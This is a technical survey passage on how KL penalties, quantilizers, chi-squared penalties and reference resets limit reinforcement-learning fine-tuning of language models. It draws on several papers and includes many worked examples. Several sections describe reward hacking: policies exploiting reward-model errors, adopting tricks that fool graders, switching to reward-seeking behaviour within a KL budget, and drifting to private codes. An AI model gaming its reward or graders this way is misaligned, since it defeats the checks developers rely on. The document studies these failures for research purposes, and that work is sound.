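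Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails, because its normaliser, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β. But if the true value V and the proxy's error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

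To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling gives little information about extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could always do something that the reference does about once in 630,000 responses.

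This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. The result also doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true value. In their example, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores gains nothing even if the errors are light-tailed.

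Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. With a cap of 10, moving 0.1% of the probability can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. But a cap can distort the task. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for instance, may have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can weight large probability ratios more heavily, rules out unlimited reward gains at a fixed budget. The proof covers tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not power laws like the 1/t² example.

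### A reference that only predicts a trusted agent

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a weakness in the reference. Designers want to anchor the policy to an agent they trust, such as a careful person, but they have only a model that learned to predict that agent.

Training a reference to predict a trusted agent keeps KL(trusted‖reference) small, but a policy can stay close to the reference and still diverge without limit from the trusted agent. Suppose the reference gives probability 0.001 to an action the trusted agent never takes, and otherwise matches it. KL(trusted‖reference) is then only 0.001 nats. For a policy that always takes that action, KL(policy‖reference) is 6.9 nats, but KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite.

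More training data might seem to solve this by shrinking the 0.001. Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal predictor it doesn't, at least in new situations. Their predictor considers every computable explanation of the trusted agent's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the trusted agent well so far.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and pursues nearly the highest possible reward afterwards.
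3. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the data can't favour the first. The second has less weight only because it is longer. If it needs Δ extra bits, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ.
4. Once the event happens, the predictor still gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least roughly that share of the probability. A policy can switch to it for at most about 0.69Δ nats.

The extra code has to describe the reward, the event and the level of reward to aim for. If it took 100 bits, the switch would add up to 69 nats of KL divergence in total over the agent's lifetime. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the trusted agent behaves. Giving the predictor more data affects the bound only by making the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

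No real language model is an ideal predictor of this kind, so an experiment tested part of the argument on the Mixtral base model. A copy of Mixtral played a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. The reference was also the unmodified Mixtral model, and the policy's design guaranteed that its total KL divergence from the reference stayed within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

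With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added very little. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy used almost all of it on the same switch and only partly succeeded in making it. GPT-3.5 preferred the reference model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

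Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the teacher was silent just as often at 10 nats and more often at 20. This is good evidence for watching the total divergence as well as the per-token average. The experiment also shows that a modest budget is enough to allow a simple pattern that a human teacher would hardly ever follow. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment does not show that highly rewarded behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem also requires. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

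One proposed remedy is a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible explanation of the trusted agent, rather than an average across those explanations. If one plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, so does the reference. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy within 10 nats of this reference is also within 10 nats of the trusted agent. But nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large model, so the guarantee hasn't been tested experimentally.

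### Limiting how much more likely a response can become

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without a KL penalty. It ranks responses by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that also covers a response lying across the cut-off. In the three-response example with A, B and C, C has the highest reward and a reference probability of 0.05. With q = 0.1, C fills half of the top tenth and B fills the rest, so the quantilizer picks each half the time.

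Suppose a policy can make no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. With q = 0.001, a disaster that the reference causes one time in a million can happen at most one time in a thousand. This limit also keeps the KL divergence to at most 6.9 nats, but a policy limited only by a KL budget of 6.9 nats could raise the same disaster's probability to about 55%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The method's main weakness is that it needs a reference that rarely produces harmful responses. If a tenth of the reference's responses are harmful and those responses score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only harmful responses.

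Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference, yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell when they used it. This is some indirect evidence that such a cap does not prevent over-optimisation when it is loose and errors are common. Heavy-tailed errors cause a milder failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail than it does, selecting responses with higher and higher proxy scores brings the average true value back to the reference's.

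The choice of q is also unresolved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent might set it for itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that optimising less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts harmless plans as well as harmful ones.

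A chi-squared penalty strongly discourages large increases in an outcome's probability relative to the reference, but doesn't forbid them. The χ² divergence is the average of π/π_ref under the policy, minus 1, although some definitions halve it. If the policy always produces an outcome that the reference produces with probability 0.001, the χ² divergence is 999. If the outcome were half as likely under the reference, the χ² divergence would about double, while the KL divergence would increase by 0.69 nats.

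Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical reason for penalizing χ² divergence from the reference. They prove that if a reward model learned from the reference's responses, its typical error on a new policy's responses is at most its typical error on the reference's responses times the square root of 1 + χ², up to a constant factor. Their method, χPO, combines the χ² and KL penalties by adding the probability ratio between the policy and the reference to the logarithm of that ratio, which DPO uses. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under χPO can make a response more likely than it was under the reference by a factor of about 1 + R/β at most, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are roughly 11 and 22,000.

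One of their examples has four possible responses. The preference data happen to contain neither the good response nor the bad one, and the learned reward has them the wrong way round. At β = 0.1 the best policies under the learned reward are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | KL penalty | χ² and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
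| Good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.016 |

The average true reward is 0.30 under the reference, 0.03 with the KL penalty and 0.36 with the combined penalty. Much of the gap between the two penalties comes from using the same β for both, and raising β to 0.5 brings the KL policy up to 0.33. Huang and colleagues prove that the difference between the penalties matters more as the dataset grows, because no setting of β lets DPO improve as quickly as χPO. Their guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best policy, and it applies only to comparisons with policies whose responses the reference already produces reasonably often.

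The χ² penalty also works without further training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies it when choosing among sampled responses, and proves that results stop getting worse beyond a certain number of samples. It also proves that the reference's coverage of good responses and the reward model's error limit what any such method can achieve. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls the χ² approach pessimistic because it increases a response's probability linearly with its reward, whereas a KL penalty increases it exponentially.

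### Penalising the states a policy reaches

In a task with many steps, small changes to each action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At any moment, the trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so a penalty on actions is small, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

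They therefore penalise the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

with each gain in standard deviations under the base policy and χ² measured between the occupancy measures. With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.95 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. The guarantee is narrow, because the proxy gain has to exceed 0.8 for the bound to be positive and can't exceed 1 at that divergence.

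Occupancy measures are impractical to calculate exactly, so a second network learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output provides the estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

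| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

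The ordinary KL penalty already prevented the worst results in every task. The occupancy penalty mainly left more room to improve, most clearly in glucose control, where the KL policy did no better than the base policy. For the chat model, each response counts as a single action, so penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. The χ² penalty's lead there was small compared with the variation between KL runs.

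These results are also best cases, because picking the best strength for each penalty requires the true reward, which a developer facing a real reward-hacking problem does not have. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which should make a bad guess less harmful.

### Faults in the reference model

All of these penalties measure distance from a reference, so they tend to preserve whatever the reference does wrong. Suppose the reference produces a correct solution with probability 0.30 and a trick that fools the grader with probability 0.02, and the grader rewards both equally. The KL optimum preserves the ratio between equally rewarded responses, so even if training removes every answer the grader rejects, the trick still makes up about 6% of what is left.

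If the reward did penalize the trick, training could remove it with little KL divergence from the reference. Giving up something the reference does 6% of the time adds only 0.06 nats. Common faults are harder to remove, because giving up something the reference does 90% of the time adds 2.3 nats.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured this effect in models whose graders accept both correct and hacked answers. In one setting, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of hacked answers below the base model's level. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. In another setting, training without the penalty left only hacked answers and zero accuracy, so staying close to the base model's mix of correct and hacked answers would have been much better.

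## Does a reference model limit what a policy can learn, and should it be updated?

A KL penalty discourages any response that is rare under the reference, including a good one. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and a correct solution earns 1 more point of reward than a wrong one. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference's odds of a correct solution by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the best policy solves the problem about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and it solves the problem more than 99% of the time.

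The change is abrupt because β is inside an exponential. For this problem, the best policy passes 50% at β = 0.072. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. At that value the multiplier is larger than 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty rules out almost nothing that earns a clearly higher reward.

Sampling separately limits what a policy can learn, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces during training. If a policy solves a problem once in a million attempts on average, it needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of producing at least one correct solution, and lowering β does not help.

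The usual algorithms also learn nothing from a prompt when every response fails. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so if every response fails, every reward equals the average. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) measured how common this is with a small network whose chance of success was about 0.4%. At the start of training, roughly 90% of the groups contained no success, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

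The limits from the penalty and from sampling are easy to confuse because the reference is usually the model that training started from, so both depend on the same small probability. However, a lower β or a newer reference relaxes the penalty, while more attempts or correct solutions from another source improve sampling. Training on easier problems can also help. If a solution needs two unusual steps, each with probability 0.001, the policy will almost never produce both. Training on problems that need only one of the steps could raise each probability to 0.5, and the policy would then produce both steps a quarter of the time if they are still independent.

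### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the best-known recipe without a reference penalty. Its developers argue that the penalty suits training meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning, because that model has to move a long way. They also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, which removes one of the main reasons for staying near the reference.

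The recipe took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's training of the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many steps. The published breakdown starts from plain GRPO at 30% and adds five changes one at a time, but removing the KL penalty isn't among them. The result therefore shows that a model can do well without the penalty, but doesn't show whether removing it helped. The test also scores only final answers, so it wouldn't detect whether the reasoning became harder to read.

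*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

DAPO still limits how fast the policy changes by clipping each update, as PPO does. Once a token's probability has risen by a set factor since the current batch of responses was generated, the algorithm stops pushing it up. The usual limit is 1.2, which lets a token with probability 0.01 rise to only 0.012. DAPO reports that this held back unlikely tokens and reduced the variety of the responses, so it raises the upper limit to 1.28. At that rate, a token's probability could go from one in a million to one half in a little over 50 batches, provided the token appeared in them. Clipping compares the policy with a very recent copy of itself, so it slows the policy without restricting where it ends up.

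### Where the penalty does its damage

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied how the KL penalty hinders learning on a task small enough to inspect token by token. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

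Nearly all of the model's working needed no change. It went wrong at a few points where it had to process an extra digit and tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. Vassoyan and colleagues call these critical tokens. Whenever the model got one wrong, its final answer was wrong too. The model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 for N = 3 and by 0.13 for N = 7.

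A standard penalty penalizes changes from the reference model at the same rate at every token, including critical ones. Vassoyan and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty at each token by the reference model's certainty raised to a power. With a power of 10, for example, a token with certainty 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty and one with certainty 0.6 keeps less than 1%. With this weighting, a model that had learned seven-digit addition learned eight-digit addition much better than one trained with the standard penalty. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to where it had started.

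The method depends on the reference being uncertain where it is wrong. If the reference is confidently wrong, the penalty stays at full strength where the policy needs to change. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Addition with a fixed layout is also an unusually clear-cut case. In ordinary prose, a model can be uncertain because several words would do equally well, and a weaker penalty there would let the policy's word choice drift for no benefit.

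### Does training go beyond the base model?

If sampling is the tighter limit, removing the penalty should not be enough to give a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training with automatically checked answers mostly doesn't add new abilities. They found that the base model could already generate the reasoning their trained models produced. As training continued, the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed. Six training algorithms gave similar results, which is consistent with a sampling limit because all six learn from the policy's own responses. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

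Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. The base model gives every possible response some probability, so no response is strictly outside its range. Testers can measure whether it succeeds within some number of attempts. Given 1,000 attempts, a base model that solves a problem one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so training that makes it reliable looks like sharpening an existing ability. If the base model solves the problem one time in a million, it will almost certainly fail all 1,000 attempts, and the same training looks like it added a new ability.

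The best-known reply is ProRL, a method for long training runs that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. They kept a KL penalty but reset the reference from time to time, and trained on a wide mix of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also holds that training can go beyond the base model, in this case by using a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. The two-step example gives a reason to expect this, because success on the easier problems changes what the policy samples on the harder ones.

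These positions are compatible if the outcome depends on the training problems. A short run on problems that the base model sometimes solves mostly reinforces what the base model already does. But a longer run on graded problems can raise the probability of outputs that were at first far too unlikely to be sampled. The disagreement therefore gives little reason to blame the reference penalty, and ProRL is a counterexample to the idea that a developer has to remove it.

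### When removing a KL term causes collapse

Kaddour's experiments seem to be strong evidence for keeping the KL penalty. Small transformers learned from scratch to reverse a sequence of symbols and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. On seven-symbol sequences, GRPO's final error rate was 14.5% with the KL term and 66.6% without it. On eight-symbol sequences, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. On longer sequences, GRPO without the term learned nothing useful.

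But the KL term in these runs penalised divergence from the snapshot of the policy that had generated the current batch, so the reference changed with every batch. Kaddour used these snapshots because the networks had no pretrained version to stay close to. The result shows that a policy making several updates from the same batch needs something to stop it moving too far from the responses it is learning from. It isn't evidence for or against keeping the policy close to where it began.

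Another of Kaddour's tests shows how this short-range anchor works. Kaddour removed groups from GRPO's loss when every response in them earned the same reward, and the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. These groups carry no information about which response is better, but their KL term probably corrects a side effect of the other updates. Because all prompts share the same weights, an update from an informative group also shifts the policy's behaviour on other prompts, and the KL term on the uninformative groups pulls that behaviour back towards the snapshot.

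Kaddour's method builds its training target by multiplying the snapshot's probability for each sampled response by the exponential of a standardised score, then renormalising within the group. It trains the policy to match this target, which follows the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the latest snapshot as the reference. On ten-symbol sequences, the method's error was 7.4%, and removing the snapshot's probabilities from the target raised it to more than 99%.

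In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a longer-lived anchor for a similar purpose. Their reward shrinks with every token of reasoning, which pushes the model towards short answers. They warn that a policy can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if it changes too quickly, so they penalise divergence from a reference that they replace with the current policy at regular intervals. On grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave responses 22% shorter than when it was trained without the discount, while accuracy stayed at 91%. They report no run without the penalty, so their results don't show how much it helped to keep accuracy steady.

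An anchor can also fail to prevent a collapse. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO until its score on the 2024 AIME peaked. When training continued past that peak, the share of correct answers on the training problems kept rising while the AIME score fell. The model was learning habits that worked on the training problems but did not carry over to new ones. The reward was accurate throughout, so the model was not exploiting grading errors.

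They then restarted from the peak with a KL penalty, using the peak model as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1 the score held steady but stopped improving. Performance fell quickly when they used the original base model as the reference instead, presumably because the penalty pulled the policy back towards a weaker model.

Their measurements suggest why. With a higher β, KL(policy‖reference), the penalised quantity, fell sharply, but KL(reference‖policy) fell much less. The policy had therefore kept mostly to things the reference might write while dropping many of the solutions the reference used. This can happen because KL(policy‖reference) rises only slightly when the policy drops some of the reference's behaviour. The pattern held with two different estimators of the divergence, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the estimator.

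### What developers do now

Accounts of current practice disagree partly because algorithms with the same name can use different anchors. Kaddour describes GRPO as the de facto standard for training large models on automatically checked answers. DeepSeek's original version penalizes KL divergence from a reference such as the model after supervised training. Kaddour's version penalizes divergence from the latest snapshot instead, and Ayoub and colleagues use GRPO with a reference that they update. DAPO, which builds on GRPO, has no KL penalty.

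DeepSeek-R1 falls between keeping a fixed reference and having none. Huang, Wu and colleagues cite it as using a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 and periodically updating the reference. With that coefficient, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In such a run, the penalty probably does more to smooth training than to limit which solutions the model can adopt.

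Published recipes that reward checkable answers tend to use a weak or moving anchor, or none. Fixed references are still common where the training signal comes from human preferences or from a model that imitates them, since those signals become unreliable on unfamiliar text. The evidence for this pattern comes from a few published methods, mostly for open models. DAPO's developers complain that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reports on their reasoning models omit key training details, and their own first attempt with GRPO scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result. For most commercial models, no public document shows whether the developer used a reference penalty or how strong it was.

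### What a reset costs

Resetting the reference means replacing it with the current policy and carrying on. The penalty drops to zero at that moment, and the policy can move just as far again. The total effect is easy to calculate if each round of training reaches its optimum. After one round,

π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β).

The next round uses π₁ as its reference, so

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β).

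After m rounds the exponent is mr/β, the same as after a single round with a coefficient of β/m. Song and Zhu (2026) derive the same result in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*.

The example with responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, shows how quickly this adds up at β = 1:

| Round | Equivalent β | Average reward | Probability of C | KL from current reference | KL from original reference |
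|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 2.54 |

Four rounds with three resets between them give the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. A developer who tracked only the divergence from the current reference would never see more than 0.28 nats, and would see it falling in the last two rounds, even though the policy would have moved 2.54 nats from the original model. Anyone who resets the reference should keep a copy of the original and measure against that as well.

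Resets have the same effect on the one-in-a-million solution. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces it 2% of the time after one round and more than 99% of the time after two. This is useful if the solution is correct, but resets would raise the probability of a trick that fools the grader just as readily.

Resets also make accidental changes permanent. Suppose the original model uses two equally rewarded phrasings half the time each, and noise in training shifts the split to 80 to 20. With a fixed reference, the shift incurs a penalty of 0.19β, which pulls the policy back. After a reset, the penalty is measured from the 80 to 20 split, so nothing pulls the policy back and later accidents can add to the shift. This doesn't happen in the idealised calculation, where equally rewarded responses keep their original ratio through any number of resets. But real training is noisy, and a policy with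 frequent resets could drift a long way from human wording without the reward ever favouring the change.

Song and Zhu tested the β/m rule on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one task the model chose which safety test an agent should run next, and in the other it chose the next step in checking a physics problem. They trained it for eight rounds at β = 0.375, with a new reference each round, so the rule predicts an equivalent β of 0.047 at the end. The model's behaviour matched β values about three times as high, 0.14 in one task and 0.16 in the other. This means the eight rounds loosened the anchor about as much as the rule predicts for two or three rounds.

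The shortfall arose because training stopped too soon. With β at 1.5 or more, the optimum was close to the reference, the policy nearly reached it in each round, and the rule held well. At lower values, the optimum was too far away for the policy to reach with the available updates. The rule is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much resets loosen the anchor when each round stops short of its optimum. The tasks were also very simple, with at most seven options at each step and rewards the researchers set in advance.

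### Moving the reference

Trust-region DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applies resets to preference training. It either copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps or keeps blending a small fraction of the policy's weights into the reference during training. In DPO with β = 1, once the log-ratio for the preferred response exceeds the one for the rejected response by 2, the loss pushes them apart with a weight of only 0.12. Copying the policy into the reference sets both log-ratios to zero and returns the weight to 0.5, so the policy goes on separating a pair it had nearly finished learning.

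Blending the policy into the reference still loosens the anchor, but more slowly than a full reset. If the reference's log-probabilities move a tenth of the way towards the policy's after each round, ten rounds loosen the anchor about as much as one full reset. This is an approximation if the blending averages weights, which is only roughly the same as averaging log-probabilities.

WARP, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, also uses a running average of the policy's weights as its KL anchor. Developers train several copies of the model separately, merge their weights, and move the merged model part of the way back towards the weights it started from. They then start another round from the result. How far they move back determines the trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model, and they can choose this after training instead of guessing a value of β beforehand.

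### Pulling the policy back

Elastic Reset moves the policy and leaves the original model as a fixed point to return to. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. During training, keep a running average of the policy's weights, which starts at the original model.
2. Every n steps, replace the policy with the average.
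3. Reset the average to the original model and continue.

They tested it on a translation game that makes drift easy to measure. One model translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. Both models first train on human translations, then train together on French and German pairs alone, so nothing in the reward requires the intermediate text to remain good English. The researchers scored both the English and the German against human translations using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases (higher is better).

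| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reward and KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Reward and human translations | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the English as good as the frozen model's and scored only 0.3 points lower in German than training on reward alone. Mixing in human translations came fairly close to this result. The KL penalty barely helped, but it was an unusually weak anchor because its reference was a general model of English text, not the original translator. It could therefore penalize broken English but not a fluent sentence that mistranslated the French.

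The timing of the final scores also favours Elastic Reset. Training lasted 50,000 updates with a reset every 23,000, so it ended soon after the second reset, when the English had just recovered. To address this, Noukhovitch and colleagues compare the best English score at each German score across the whole run, and Elastic Reset still does better.

The reason the method works is less clear. The researchers describe the average as lying between the current policy and the original model. But with their decay of 0.99, an average updated at every step depends almost entirely on the last few hundred updates, so the original model's share is negligible after 23,000. Much of the recovery may therefore come from averaging out noise in the weights rather than from moving back towards the original model. In a second test, where GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, the method did slightly better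 than PPO with a KL penalty, scoring 0.611 for sentiment against 0.596, with similar drift.

ARMOR addresses the forgetting that Huang, Wu and colleagues found in their runs. For each prompt, the trainer adds one correct response from the reference model to the group that the policy generated. The policy therefore keeps training on solutions it might otherwise have stopped producing, and the reward favours them. The trainer adds only correct responses because including the reference model's mistakes pushed the policy away from the reference model and made training less stable.

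ARMOR also changes the clipping. It applies the usual limits to a mixture of the policy and the reference, so a token's probability can change more when the reference gives it a high probability. Under normal clipping with a factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.012. With an equal mixture and a reference probability of 0.3, it can rise to 0.072. The lower limit loosens too, so training can quickly reduce the probability of a token that is likely under the reference but leads to wrong answers.

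With these changes, the AIME score kept rising, whereas it had declined under ordinary DAPO training. The method has no KL penalty, and the trainer can update the reference at intervals. But it relies on the reference for correct solutions, so it does little for problems that the reference never solves. It also protects the wording of the reasoning only to the extent that the reference's correct solutions are well written.

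### Keeping a fixed and a recent anchor

A policy can have two penalties at once, one towards the original reference with coefficient β and one towards a recent version of itself with coefficient β′. For a fixed reward, the policy after k rounds has the form π_ref exp(s_k r), up to normalisation, where s_k measures how strongly the reward has reshaped the reference. If each round reaches its optimum,

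s_{k+1} = (1 + β′ s_k) / (β + β′).

With s₀ = 0 and β = β′ = 1, the values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, and approach 1/β = 1. With resets alone they would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the three-response example, the average reward after four rounds is 0.78 with both anchors and 1.91 with resets. With both anchors, it never passes 0.81, the most the original penalty allows. The recent anchor slows each round but doesn't change the limit, because its penalty falls to zero once the policy stops moving.

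Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use this arrangement for a problem where slowing down matters more. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward can describe such preferences. The aim is instead to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the penalty for moving away from the reference. The policy trains by competing against itself, so its opponent changes with every update and training can also go round in circles.

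Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play with only the fixed anchor converges if β is large enough. Adding the recent anchor removes that condition. A developer can then set β according to how much drift to allow and use β′ to keep training stable. The practical version of the method, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the policy's weights as the recent anchor.

Nash Prox was tested on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with a separate, larger model as the judge. Its responses beat those from Online IPO, which uses the same kind of self-play without the recent anchor, 56% of the time, and those from an online version of DPO 53% of the time. All three methods beat the supervised starting model in more than 93% of comparisons. The gain over Online IPO is modest but well outside the margin of error, and the recent anchor is the main difference between the two methods. But the judge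 compared only response quality, so the test doesn't show which policy moved further from the original model.

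## What does training against a frozen partner hold in place?

A frozen partner responds to each message the same way throughout training, so it limits what the policy's messages can achieve. Training moves the policy towards the best response to that partner, which is the policy that earns the most reward against it.

The two-picture game shows what freezing changes. Suppose the speaker uses the English meanings with probability p and the listener uses them with probability q. Their average score is

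pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The score changes with p at a rate of 2q − 1. With a listener frozen at q = 0.9, the rate is 0.8 whatever the speaker does, so training always pushes the speaker towards English. If the listener is learning too, the score changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1, so a speaker that uses English less than half the time pushes the listener away from English. Once q also falls below 0.5, training pushes both towards the swapped code.

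A KL penalty discourages odd wording that a frozen listener would accept, such as "red of of ball". But it does little to stop a model from using an ordinary sentence with a private meaning, since that sentence is already likely under the reference model.

### Negotiating with a model of people

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, used a frozen partner to train a negotiating agent. They first collected 5,808 negotiations between people. In each one, two players exchanged written messages to divide a shared set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, totaling 10 for the whole set, and the values overlapped enough that the players could not both get everything they wanted. Each player then reported the deal. If the reports differed, or there was no deal, both scored 0.

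Lewis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict these dialogues. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy to raise its own score, while its partner, a second copy, stayed fixed. They fixed the partner because updating both agents had made them diverge from human language, although they give no figures for that version. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. This gave the agent a second anchor, and the results don't show the effect of each one separately.

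In some tests they added planning. The agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average outcome. Scores in the table count a failed negotiation as 0:

| Agent | Score against frozen model | Deals with frozen model | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
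| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

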